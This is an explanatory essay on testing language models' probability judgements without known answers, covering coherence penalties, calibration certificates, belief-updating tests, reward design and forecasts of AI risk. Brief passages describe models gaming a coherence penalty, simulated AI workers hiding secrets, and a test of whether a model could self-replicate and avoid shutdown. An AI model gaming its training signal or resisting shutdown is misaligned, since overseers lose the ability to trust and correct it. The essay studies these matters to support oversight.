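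Irrelevant remarks made it much more incoherent, in some cases by a factor of about ten. Incoherence rose most when the person asking expressed optimism about the stock, or said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Even a note that the person had drunk coffee that morning, or that their phone battery was at 70%, had a significant effect. This may be because such a note pulls the credences in an event and in its negation in the same direction. For example, if a mention of 70% moved credences of 0.3 and 0.7 a tenth of the way towards 0.7, they would become 0.34 and 0.70, which add up to 1.04.

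Researchers can also run these tests on questions that nobody can answer yet. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, the mean profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the mean profit for the next day's return.

Simpler checks reveal similar problems. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, whether a label applied to a passage and, separately, whether it didn't. The sum of the two probabilities differed from one by 0.064 on average, about five times what the noise in repeated answers would produce. For Qwen3.8-27B, the difference was 0.293 when they read the probability from the model's first word and 0.122 when they asked it to write a number. A language model may therefore have no single credence to test, and an overseer needs to decide which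 of these numbers people will act on.

### Different answers to different people

A model can also be coherent within each conversation but not between them, like the model that told the insurer's lawyer 0.7 and the owner's grandchildren 0.3. A bettor who sold the guilt ticket to the model for 70 cents in the first conversation and bought it back for 30 cents in the second would make 40 cents.

Dragonevskiy counts such differences as incoherence and argues that ordinary training produces them. Suppose half the authors in a collection of texts assert a claim and half deny it, and the two groups tend to write in different styles. A model that predicts these texts perfectly might give the claim 0.6 when the question is in one style and 0.4 when it is in the other. More data or a larger model would not remove the difference, because style is evidence about which author is writing. But it isn't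 evidence about the claim when the person asking chose the style. This test therefore assumes that who asks, and how, has no bearing on the answer, an assumption that testing coherence within a single conversation doesn't need.

### Training on the penalty

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using the guaranteed profit as a training penalty. Developers could generate logically related questions, collect a model's answers and penalise the profit, without human labels or known outcomes. The proposal builds on earlier checks by Paleka and colleagues (2025) on forecasts linked by negation, conjunction and conditional probability. According to Andrews, they found substantial violations even in models that used extended reasoning, and more consistent forecasters were more accurate. By de Finetti's theorem, if the profit is zero, no further check of the same answers can show them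 to be incoherent.

But a model can avoid the penalty without learning anything. Its credences in a claim and its negation are coherent if it gives both 0.5, or if it picks one at random to give 1 and gives the other 0. Dragonevskiy's experiments ran into both problems. Training against a Dutch-book penalty reduced the profit on negations by a factor of about a hundred, but half the runs collapsed into uninformative answers. Adding a term that rewarded calibration on checkable questions prevented this collapse. However, a model with 7 billion parameters had near-zero incoherence while being almost maximally confident on most items.

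This makes it risky to rely on the correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy. The models in that comparison had not been trained against the coherence score, so their coherence may have come from whatever also made them accurate. A model trained with the penalty could become coherent without becoming accurate. Andrews accepts that coherence is not enough and recommends the penalty only alongside other training signals.

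### What incoherence proves about calibration

Incoherence can sometimes show that a model is miscalibrated even when no outcomes are known. Suppose an overseer has thousands of files on unsolved fires, and the model's average credence is 0.5 that the owner set the fire and 0.6 that the owner didn't. The true frequencies must add up to 1, but these averages add up to 1.1, so their errors must total at least 0.1, or an average of 0.05 per question.

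Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, works out how far this kind of reasoning can go. A model's answers can be coherent without being calibrated, since they can fit together perfectly and have nothing to do with the truth. They can also be calibrated without being coherent on each file. Suppose the model always answers correctly, with 0 or 1, when asked whether the owner did it, but answers 0.5 when asked whether the owner didn't do it. If half the owners are guilty, both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, yet the two credences on every file add up to 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1.

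So an overseer can't treat average incoherence as the amount of miscalibration. Kato shows the difference with four equally common pairs of answers.

| Credence that the owner did it | Credence that the owner didn't | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The average credence is 0.5 for both questions, so the averages are uninformative. Suppose the answers in the first column are calibrated. Then every owner in the third row is innocent, and the second-column answer of 0.75 should have been 1. Every owner in the fourth row is guilty, and the second-column answer of 0.25 should have been 0. The answers of 0.50 may be calibrated, since half of those owners are innocent. The second column is therefore off by 0.25 on half the files, which averages to 0.125 for the column and 0.0625 across both questions. Kato proves that no other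 assumption about who was guilty makes this overall average smaller. The average distance of the pairs from coherence is 0.1875, three times the calibration error the overseer can prove.

Kato calls a proven minimum of this kind a certificate, and sought certificates for four systems on two sets of texts. Each system had to say which topic a text belonged to. For each topic, it also had to say whether the text belonged to it and whether the text didn't. Kato registered the analysis in advance and didn't use the correct topics to compute the certificates.

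| System | AG News | DBpedia-14 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.029 | Not tested after the pilot |
| Eikos-4B | 0.095 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.185 | 0.194 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.070 | 0.032 |

All seven certificates were positive, and together they hold with 95% confidence. Qwen3.5-4B's certificate of 0.194 means that its answers differed from the true frequencies by at least 19.4 percentage points, averaged over the questions with fixed weights. Kato then used the correct topics to estimate the real errors, and the certificates were between about half and nine tenths of those estimates.

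A certificate doesn't show which answers are miscalibrated. If the model's credences that the owner did it average 0.5 and its credences that the owner didn't average 0.6, all the error could be in either set. A certificate of zero means "not refuted", because perfectly coherent answers always get zero, however badly calibrated they are. Asking only one question about each fire also always gives zero, because the owners could have been guilty at exactly the rates the model gave.

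### Why you can't expect to change your mind in one direction

Coherence tests compare credences at one time. Another test concerns changes over time. Suppose you have a credence of 0.2 that the owner set the fire, and you are about to find out whether the owner had recently increased the insurance. As in the earlier example, you think an owner who planned arson would have done so with a chance of 0.6, and an innocent one with a chance of 0.1. You therefore give an increase a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2. By Bayes' rule, finding one would raise your credence to 0.6, and finding none would lower it to 0.1. Your expected credence afterwards is

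0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2

which is where you started. This isn't a coincidence. For any claim A and evidence E, the laws of probability require that

P(A) = P(E) × P(A | E) + P(not-E) × P(A | not-E)

If you expected the evidence to raise your credence on average, you should have raised it already. For example, someone whose prior is 0.1 expects to end at 0.4 with probability 0.15 and at about 0.047 with probability 0.85, for an average of 0.1. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale, meaning that its expected future value equals its current value.

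A rational person can sometimes predict the probable direction of their next change of mind, although people often summarise the property by saying they can't. In the example you are 80% sure that your credence will fall, but the probable fall is small and the improbable rise is large, so they cancel out on average.

The property also limits how much your credences should move. If we measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.5, a rational reasoner's expected squared change in credence equals their expected fall in uncertainty. The table compares three readers who all start with a credence of 0.2 and think there is a 0.2 chance of finding an increase.

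| Credence after an increase | Credence after no increase | Average credence afterwards | Expected squared change | Expected fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.080 | 0.056 |

The third reader reacts too strongly to the increase and fails both tests. The second reader reacts just as strongly but passes both, because their credences would be right for someone who gave the increase a 0.8 chance if the owner was guilty and a 0.05 chance if the owner was innocent. The tests can't show that this reader is wrong, since those chances are part of the reader's prior.

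### Testing how models update

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' changes of mind are predictable. A judge model estimated another model's confidence at successive stages of its reasoning. The Martingale Score is the slope of a line fitted to predict each change in confidence from the confidence just before it. A positive score means that high credences tend to rise and low ones to fall, or at least to rise less. The paper calls this belief entrenchment.

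He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, debates from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. A score of 0.1 means that a model with a credence of 0.8 moves up by 0.05 more per step than one with a credence of 0.3. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups, averaging 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for the Reddit debates. Asking the models to think critically hardly helped. Scores further from zero went with worse Brier scores on forecasting questions, but the researchers didn't find this link for decisions about papers.

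The test depends more on priors than it appears to. The laws of probability guarantee an average change of zero according to the reasoner's own expectations, but the actual average depends on how often the claims are true. Suppose a cautious reader gives 0.4 to claims of which 20% are true and 0.6 to claims of which 80% are true, and then learns all the answers. The average credence falls from 0.4 to 0.2 in the first group and rises from 0.6 to 0.8 in the second. That reader would get a large positive score for entrenchment despite updating perfectly, because the starting credences were wrong. The score's sensitivity to starting credences may also partly explain why it predicts accuracy.

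Measurement error causes a different problem. If a judge happens to read a model's confidence as too high, the next reading will probably be lower, and it will look as if the model has changed its mind. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, show that for a perfectly rational reasoner, the measured slope would be

−(variance of the error) / (variance of the credences + variance of the error)

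If the credences have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.05, the score is −0.059, which looks like overreaction to evidence. Such errors lower the score, so they probably don't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found.

Akke and colleagues corrected for the error and tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had to choose chemical and biological experiments and learn from the results. All of them overreacted to new data, most of all to the first batch. This is compatible with the earlier finding by He and colleagues, who mostly studied models reasoning without new evidence, whereas these models received new results at every step. A model could become too fixed in its opinion as it reasons and still give too much weight to new evidence.

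*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the property to a model's own answers, requiring that its credences not drift systematically as it conditions on the answers it has already generated. An overseer could use this on the warehouse question by having the model answer repeatedly from the same file. If the credence climbed steadily from 0.6 to 0.8, the model would be treating its own answers as new evidence about the fire.

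### Questions with a stipulated prior

An overseer can also avoid disputes about priors by inventing a world and fixing its probabilities. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built three such worlds, about peer review, companies that might default on their debts, and AI workers that might leak secrets. Because they wrote the rules, they can calculate the correct probability for every case.

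In the world about secrets, a simulated worker files reports under random strings of 16 letters. Half the time, it hides a one-letter secret at a position in the string that depends on the type of report. Suppose a memo reveals that the secret is one of the eight letters from a to h, and the letter at the relevant position is a "d". The chance of a "d" was 1/8 if the worker hid the secret there and 1/26 if the string was entirely random. The likelihood ratio is 26/8 = 3.25 and the prior odds are 1, so the correct credence that the worker hid the secret is 3.25/4.25, or about 0.765.

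Dai and colleagues gave 16 models 25 solved examples from each world and scored their credences on new cases by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected extra logarithmic penalty for reporting a given credence instead of the correct one. If the correct credence were 0.765, an answer of 0.5 would score 0.148. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on peer review and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the other two worlds. Extra examples didn't always help. In peer review, going from no examples to 50 improved Jev's average score from 0.248 to 0.203 but worsened GPT-5.6 Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411.

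However, the models never see the rules. The memo about the worker doesn't mention that the position depends on the type of report, and 25 examples may not be enough to work that out. The credence of 0.765 is right for someone who knows the rules, but a model that doesn't know them has different total evidence, which might make a different credence rational. A poor score could therefore reflect bad reasoning, an unlucky guess about the rules or a reasonable prior that happened not to suit this world. Dai and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier benchmark, BLInD, in which the model receives all the probabilities and has to calculate the answer. That removes the ambiguity but mostly tests arithmetic.

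### Good, conflicting and irrelevant evidence

A looser test checks only whether evidence moves a model's confidence in the right direction. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science, trivia and arithmetic questions with different kinds of supporting text. Both models are old, so the results may not apply to current ones. The table shows GPT-4o's results on the science questions.

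| Text supplied | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 0.730 |
| Correct evidence | 0.986 | 0.915 |
| Correct evidence plus some false sentences | 0.977 | 0.905 |
| False evidence | 0.875 | 0.675 |
| Evidence for a different question | 0.861 | 0.700 |

Correct evidence raised the model's confidence, as it should. Evidence for a different question should have made no difference, but it lowered confidence by about as much as false evidence did. When Kim and colleagues used text from an entirely different subject, confidence and accuracy moved back towards the results with no text. GPT-3.5 had a more serious problem with arithmetic, where false evidence raised its confidence from 0.740 to 0.931 while its accuracy fell from 0.078 to 0.023.

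The results for irrelevant text are the hardest to justify, since few sensible priors would make a passage about volcanoes bear on a question about enzymes. The results for false evidence are less clear. Kim and colleagues measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave, and that answer could change with the text. If GPT-3.5 treated a false explanation as reliable and switched to the answer it supported, higher confidence might have been a reasonable response to a misleading source. A cleaner test would measure the model's credence in one fixed claim before and after each text.

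### A strange prior can pass

Someone who expects emeralds to be grue can pass all tests of coherence and updating. Until 2030, they expect every new emerald to look green, as everyone else does, so even a test on real evidence wouldn't show anything unusual in how they update. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% and is still coherent on any set of questions.

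Worlds with stipulated priors don't solve this problem, because a model could follow the stated rules during an exercise, calculate 0.765 correctly, and then go back to its own prior when someone asks about a real fire.

On the warehouse question, a model that thinks owners set one in a thousand such fires would update on the file's likelihood ratio of 6 and report 0.006. A model that thinks they set 99% of them would report 0.998. Both models, like the ones that reported 0.4 and 0.6, could pass every test of coherence and conditionalization. People want more than consistency from an informant, as Dogramaci and Horowitz's example of the conspiracy theorist showed. The overseer can mark 0.006 as a mistake only by objecting to the prior of one in a thousand.

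## Whether a good record on checkable questions carries over

A prior of one in a thousand that the owner set the fire can be coherent, but it would do badly on fires whose cause was later established. Suppose investigators established the cause of 100 warehouse fires and found that owners had set 20 of them. A model that assigned a credence of 0.2 to each owner's guilt before reading the files would have an average Brier penalty of 0.16. The average would be 0.20 with a prior of 0.001 and 0.78 with a prior of 0.99.

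An overseer who thinks the evidence permits many priors could therefore choose among them by scoring each model on questions with known answers, then trusting the best one on the rest. This could even distinguish between the priors of 0.2 and 0.1 that led to credences of 0.6 and 0.4 on the unsolved fire. Finding that 20 of 100 owners in solved cases were guilty would be about 85 times as likely with a true rate of 0.2 as with 0.1. The overseer would then have a reason to prefer 0.6, without deciding whether uniqueness is true.

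### Rewarding a model for knowing when it is right

Developers can build this idea into reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries out answers and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. On checkable questions, the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a careful solution, and false confidence costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence as well, and subtract the Brier penalty. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

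c − (q − c)²

With a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. With a confidence of 0.2, a correct answer scores 0.36 and a wrong one scores −0.04.

It might seem that a model could do well by giving answers it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Damani and colleagues prove that this doesn't pay. If an answer has a chance p of being correct, its expected Brier penalty is (p − q)² + p(1 − p), as in the first warehouse example. The expected reward is p minus that penalty, which simplifies to

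p² − (p − q)²

For any answer, the best confidence to report is p, its real chance of being correct, and the expected reward is then p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

This doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. The table gives the expected reward for an honest report under three schemes.

| Chance that the answer is correct | Correctness minus Brier penalty | Brier penalty alone | Correctness minus logarithmic penalty |
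|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.24 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.57 |

Under either of the last two schemes, a model whose best answer has a 60% chance of being correct would score higher by giving an answer that is certainly false and reporting 0% confidence in it. Adding the Brier penalty to the correctness reward removes that incentive.

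The proof describes the best possible behaviour on the questions that the reward covers, so experiments are needed to show how a trained model behaves on other questions. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model had to notice when its evidence was incomplete. They then tested it on six other collections covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

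The table shows accuracy and calibration error. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, with answers sorted into ten groups by confidence.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
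| Reward with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with the new reward nearly eliminated miscalibration on HotpotQA and barely reduced accuracy. Some of the benefit carried over to other questions, where the calibration error was 0.21, about half that of the untrained model but still seven times the error on HotpotQA. The usual reward increased the error on those other questions. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the error was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects.

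They also had the model answer the same question several times and added up its confidence in each distinct answer. The totals, which shouldn't exceed 1, were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar subjects. Like other coherence tests, this one needs no answer key, so it could also reveal some failures of transfer on questions we can't check.

More recent work has reduced the errors, but the problem remains. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model, Qwen3-8B, on either mathematics or programming and tested it on both. With the reward that Damani and colleagues had used, the calibration error on programming was 0.075 after training on programming and 0.228 after training on mathematics. The error on mathematics was similar either way, at 0.159 after training on mathematics and 0.170 after training on programming. How much calibration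 a model loses on a new subject may therefore depend on which subjects are involved, and an overseer can't measure the loss on a subject that has no known answers.

Fan and colleagues also found that models that write their confidence as a number tend to use only a few values. Their method reserves two symbols in the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. The credence is the high-confidence symbol's share of the two symbols' combined probability, which training can adjust directly. Even after training on programming, the error on mathematics was 0.117.

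(A model can also learn a different skill called calibration. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained models to produce random numbers with specified probabilities, and the skill carried over to unfamiliar distributions. That doesn't help a model to know how likely its answers are to be correct.)

### Two models with the same record

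All of these tests measured transfer from one checkable subject to another, so a model could pass any number of them and still go wrong on questions that nobody can check.

Two models can have identical records on checkable questions and still disagree about an uncheckable one. Suppose an archive shows whether an owner increased the insurance before a fire, but nobody can find out whether the owner set the fire. The two models spread their credence over the four possibilities as follows.

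| Possibility | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance increased, owner guilty | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Insurance increased, owner innocent | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Insurance not increased, owner guilty | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Insurance not increased, owner innocent | 0.72 | 0.76 |

Both models give a credence of 0.2 to an increase, so they get the same penalty whatever the archive shows. Both are coherent and update correctly, but after learning that there was an increase, the first has a credence of 0.12/0.20 = 0.6 in the owner's guilt and the second has 0.08/0.20 = 0.4.

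The same construction works for any number of checkable questions. Let C be a complete set of answers to them and U an uncheckable claim. By the laws of probability,

P(C and U) = P(C) × P(U | C)

The record tests only P(C). Two models can agree on P(C) for every possible set of answers, yet have completely different values of P(U | C). Every scoring rule will give them the same score, however long the record is. The convergence theorems avoided this problem by assuming that the evidence eventually settles every question.

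An overseer might reply that only a strange model would reason well about solved fires and badly about unsolved ones. A prior that changed for no reason when a case went unsolved would resemble the one that assigns a high probability to emeralds turning blue in 2030. This reply is fair when nothing relevant distinguishes the two kinds of case. But investigators may solve some fires and not others for ordinary reasons. Perhaps an owner who plans arson destroys the evidence, whereas faulty wiring leaves clear traces.

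Suppose owners set 200 out of 1,000 fires, and investigators solve 60 of those and 540 of the rest.

| | Set by the owner | Other causes | Owner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 60 | 540 | 10% |
| Unsolved | 140 | 260 | 35% |
| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |

On the solved fires, the overseer's prior of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated, so it has a better record than the model's 0.2. But the warehouse fire is unsolved, and the right rate among unsolved fires is 0.35. With a likelihood ratio of 6, a prior of 0.35 leads to a credence of 0.76. The model's credence of 0.6 is closer to that than the overseer's 0.4, despite the overseer's better record on solved fires.

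An overseer who knew how investigators choose and solve cases could correct for this. Without that knowledge, the overseer has to assume something about how solved and unsolved fires differ, and people with different priors may make different assumptions. The record still has some value. If owners set a tenth of the solved fires, a prior of one in a thousand is defensible only if the two kinds of fire differ in a very odd way. The record is much less useful for choosing between 0.1 and 0.2.

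### Forecasters with similar records and different fears

People face the same problem when they decide whose predictions about the distant future to trust. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) points out that feedback on the accuracy of catastrophe forecasts is slow and that good short-term proxies are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute has since tested whether people who forecast accurately in the short term tend to hold any particular view of the long term.

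From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes four stages in which participants made forecasts, joined teams and revised their forecasts after discussion. They could win prizes for explanations that improved other people's accuracy. For questions resolving after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting other participants' forecasts.

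These were the median forecasts about AI at the end.

| Event | Experts on AI | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| The same, by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| The same, by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The two groups disagreed most about AI. People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological threats and nuclear war, which suggests that part of the disagreement came from general expectations about catastrophe rather than evidence about AI.

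By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate on them. It also reports that the correlations between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. An overseer who picked the most accurate forecasters would still have had to choose between very different estimates of the risk of extinction.

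Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. So a record could help an overseer exclude poor forecasters, even though it couldn't show which of the good ones to believe about 2100. The record also covers only 38 questions, and a relationship might appear when the next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

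The experts did have a better record on AI progress. Across four benchmarks, they gave an average probability of 24.6% to the results that occurred, while the superforecasters gave 9.7%. The largest surprise was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which experts had given 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. But the experts were more wrong about some climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

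Perhaps the questions about AI should count for more in judging forecasts of AI risk, but even a perfect record of forecasting benchmark results might be weak evidence that someone is right about extinction, because people can expect rapid progress without expecting it to kill everyone. In the institute's next study, people disagreed widely about extinction while agreeing that powerful AI is coming.

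Another possible record from the tournament is how well people predicted each other's forecasts. The best fifth of the superforecasters on this measure put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the best fifth of the AI experts put it at 0.24%. Both figures are much lower than their groups' overall estimates. Hadshar thinks this would justify giving more weight to the lower estimates if skill at predicting other people goes with accuracy about the world. But only five experts were in the top fifth. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members had often discussed forecasts together, so it is poor evidence that their forecasts are accurate.

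### Eight weeks of trying to agree

In April and May 2023, the institute tried a more intensive discussion with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. It recruited 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts, mostly through a funder of AI safety research and the effective altruism community. For eight weeks, the participants read background material, talked online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers could change their minds by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31.

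The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives participants' median estimates of the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity wouldn't recover.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| At the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |

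The gap shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20. The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. The discussion may not account for all of this narrowing. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

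The two groups don't seem to have disagreed because they didn't know each other's arguments, since both could summarise them well. They also didn't disagree mainly about what would happen by 2030. The best question they found for bringing the groups together was whether METR, which evaluates AI systems, or a similar organisation would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair with one person from each group, they expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

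That shows a record can sometimes help very little. The two sides had said in advance how they would respond to the same near-term result, yet they expected nearly all of their disagreement to remain.

The groups came closest when the question covered a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a population collapse or very low human wellbeing within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. They still differed greatly on timing. The concerned group's median year for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

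Some of the remaining differences look like differences in priors. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. Permissivists have these kinds of standards in mind.

### What lasting disagreement can show

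Neither study shows that permissivism is true, because the participants didn't have the same total evidence. AI researchers have seen experiments that superforecasters haven't, and superforecasters have learned from hundreds of past predictions how often dramatic forecasts fail. They couldn't share all of that evidence in eight weeks of conversation.

Still, different evidence can't be the whole explanation if everyone was perfectly rational. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the economist Robert Aumann's theorem about rational Bayesians who start with the same prior. If their credences and their rationality are common knowledge (everybody knows them, knows that everybody knows them, and so on), their credences must be the same. They needn't share their evidence, because each can learn something about the others' evidence from their credences.

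When people know each other's estimates and still disagree, at least one of Aumann's assumptions must be false. They may have different priors, they may doubt each other's rationality, or some of them may not be rational. Permissivists need the priors to differ and more than one of those priors to be rational, and persistent disagreement doesn't establish either point.

The tournament's organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), favour a less flattering explanation. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, they find the lack of movement puzzling if participants were careful Bayesians, but less so if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views when there was little risk of an embarrassing result. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the long term but not the short term, and overestimated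 how worried everyone else was. This fits the pattern an overseer should fear in a model: good behaviour on checkable questions and worse behaviour on the rest. But it doesn't show that the worried participants were wrong, since someone who expects a danger to arrive after 2030 should make extreme forecasts only about the later period.

The format probably made things worse. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement remembered hastily written notes, teams of mostly anonymous usernames and waits of more than a week for feedback. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The stated numbers may also be less reliable than they look, since in a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. One of the institute's employees thought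 the effect would be smaller for experts and superforecasters, but nobody had measured it.

Modest shifts in belief are common in projects like this. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents, about 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated. One respondent rejected the question because "Scientists’ priors are not relevant for science!", a position that is easier to hold when an experiment can settle the matter.

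### When models agree

Even if lasting disagreement doesn't prove permissivism, agreement may be evidence of uniqueness. Suppose an overseer gives the warehouse file to five models and they all report a credence between 0.55 and 0.65. The overseer might conclude that the file requires a credence of about 0.6.

The more independent the models are, the more strongly their agreement supports this. Suppose the file permits any credence from 0.3 to 0.7, and that range is divided into four equal bands. If the models reason independently and each is equally likely to land in any band, the chance that the other four land in the same band as the first is (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256. If the file instead requires one credence and all five models find it, they are certain to agree, so on these assumptions agreement is 256 times as likely if only one credence is rational.

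Suppose there is a chance s that the models all absorbed the same prior from their training. They would then agree whether or not other priors are rational, so the chance of agreement in the permissive case rises to s + (1 − s)/256.

| Chance that the models share a prior | Chance that they agree in the permissive case | Strength of the evidence for a single rational credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 | 256 |
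| 0.1 | 0.104 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.502 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 1.1 |

Even a one in ten chance that the models share a prior removes most of the evidential weight of their agreement. The real chance is probably much higher, because developers train their models on many of the same books and websites, and often train one model on another's answers. This shared training may also explain why the judges in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* so often disagreed with human voters in the same cases.

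A model's habits in stating confidence can also persist through different kinds of training. In the experiments by Fan and colleagues, the model's stated confidence already clustered on a few values before they trained it, and it still did after each of three kinds of reinforcement learning. Someone who compared only the three trained versions might have taken their agreement as independent evidence that those values were appropriate, when the clustering came from the starting model they shared.

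Shared errors also limit what an overseer gains by averaging. In the tournament, taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, because some people's mistakes cancelled out other people's. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is r, averaging their forecasts helps as much as having

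n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, nine models are worth only 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand models are worth just under two. The people in Titelbaum and Kopec's Reasoning Room were in a much better position, since no two of them were ever wrong about the same hypothesis.

Agreement among the models would be stronger evidence if the overseer chose them from developers who used different data and methods. The overseer could also measure how often the models make the same mistakes on questions with known answers, and discount their agreement accordingly. But the models may share mistakes more often on unsolved fires than on solved ones, for example if they all learned about arson from newspaper reports of solved cases.
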